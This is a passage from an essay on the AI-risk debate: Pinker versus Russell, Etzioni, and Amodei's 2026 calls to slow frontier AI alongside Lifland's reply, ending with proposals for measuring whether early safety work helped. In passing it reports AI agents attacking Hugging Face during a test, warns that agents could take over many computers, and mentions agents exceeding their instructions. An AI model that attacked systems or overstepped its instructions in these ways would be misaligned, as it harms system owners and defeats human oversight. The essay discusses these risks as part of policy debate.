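Pinker, like Zador and LeCun, thought that people who feared AI confused intelligence with the desire for power. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his 2019 essay for *Possible Minds*, he added that stories about machines with badly chosen goals are self-refuting. They assume that people are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it, and that the machine is brilliant enough to rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant.

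He trusted what he called the culture of safety, in which engineers develop technology in small steps, test it and keep adjusting it. Deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things could fail, which is what he was doing. He also doubted that testing would be enough. Intel had tried billions of sums on its Pentium chip and still missed an arithmetic fault. Testing a superhuman machine would mean simulating everything it might do in the world.

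Pinker's figures are impressive, but he explains that governments and engineers made technology safer by learning from accident statistics. This works when there are many accidents and society survives each of them, so it is less reassuring about a machine whose first serious failure society might not survive. The attack on Hugging Face also happened during a test, so testing a capable system can itself be dangerous.

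In the 2020 conversation, Pinker worried that people were misallocating their "worry budget". He asked whether we should also take steps against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils, if any imaginable catastrophe deserves attention because extinction would be so bad. Russell answered that we would if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. Pinker was right that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can justify almost anything, but Russell's argument didn't depend on a tiny probability. He expected superhuman AI to arrive and thought the usual way of building it was unsafe.

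Pinker and Russell drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Pinker thought exaggerated fear had deprived the world of a clean source of energy and might hold back AI in the same way. Russell blamed the accidents, and wrote in his article that the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity each year between 1991 and 2010 as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Both may be right, because an accident can provoke more fear than the damage justifies. In that case, even someone who cares only about AI's benefits has a reason to prevent the first bad accident.

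Etzioni compared the fears of Musk and Hawking to those of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and thought such fears came from not knowing what a new technology would do. He also complained that gloomy predictions often ignored AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Zuckerberg went further and said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars.

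Russell answered that Alan Turing, Wiener and Minsky had all raised concerns about AI, and nobody could call them ignorant of it. He argued that a nuclear engineer who points out the need to control fission is not a Luddite or an enemy of electricity. He added that without the benefits, nobody would be building AI and there would be no risk to discuss.

The charge of Luddism is easy to dismiss, since a person's motives do not show whether a warning is correct. But Etzioni was right that caution does harm if it delays something useful. If advanced AI would save 30 million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean the loss of about 0.4% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone's death by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who put that chance at 10% might easily believe it would, but if the chance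 were 0.1%, even removing the risk entirely would not be enough.

### The requests for more time in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). He also described the harm delay could do. His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believed AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

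He had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

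The time spans in Russell's asteroid calculation had shrunk to months. If the danger was a year away and the work needed two years, the work would finish a year too late even if it started immediately, so the only remedy was to postpone the danger.

Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter because he thought models then were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people to any significant extent. He now described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. This supports Hanson and LeCun, since it suggests that a year of research was more useful in 2026 than in 2019. But it also shows the danger of their advice, because by the time the research was most useful, Amodei thought too little time was left to do it.

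He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, and Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Sceptics could point out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that a slowdown might suit a company already in the lead.

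Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He still opposed a pause, which he thought neither feasible nor desirable.

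The next day, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) called this a step in the right direction but not far enough. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China was much shorter, so it could not slow down that long alone without falling behind. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

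Amodei and Lifland both wanted slower progress, but they disagreed about how long the safety work would take. Neither could cite a reliable estimate, although people had been arguing about when to start for more than a decade.

### What would show that early work helped

Training from human preferences is probably the best example of early work that proved useful. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method by 2017, and OpenAI later used it to make language models follow instructions. But the researchers had tested it on the learning programs of the time rather than designing it for imaginary superhuman machines, so Hanson could accept the example. The method also made language models easier to sell, which may have brought more powerful AI closer.

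To show that early work on a safeguard saved time, historians of AI would need to estimate how long companies would have taken to invent it when they needed it. They could look for teams that developed the same safeguard without knowing about the earlier research. Starting years ahead gained little if those teams took only months, but a lot if they took years or failed.

Another possible test is to list every failure that people concerned about safety had predicted by 2019 and count how many later appeared in real systems. The list would have to include predicted failures that never occurred, because a list of only successful warnings would have the same fault as the stories about Rutherford and the Wright brothers. Researchers would also have to check the predictions of LeCun and other sceptics in the same way, since they predicted that ordinary engineering would catch problems in time.

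The evaluators Amodei wants to place inside companies could collect better evidence. After each serious incident, they could record whether a known safeguard would have prevented it, when somebody first proposed that safeguard and why the company had not used it. If most of the effective safeguards came from work on the latest models, Hanson and LeCun were right to wait. If researchers had proposed most of them years earlier, early work was useful and the companies were slow to apply it.

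Companies could also directly test Amodei's claim about the extra year or two. Before slowing down, they would name the measures they expected to improve, such as how often agents exceed their instructions in a fixed set of tests. They would keep some of the tests secret from the people who train the models, and rerun the tests a year later on models of similar ability. If the agents exceeded their instructions just as often, the year would have improved safety very little.
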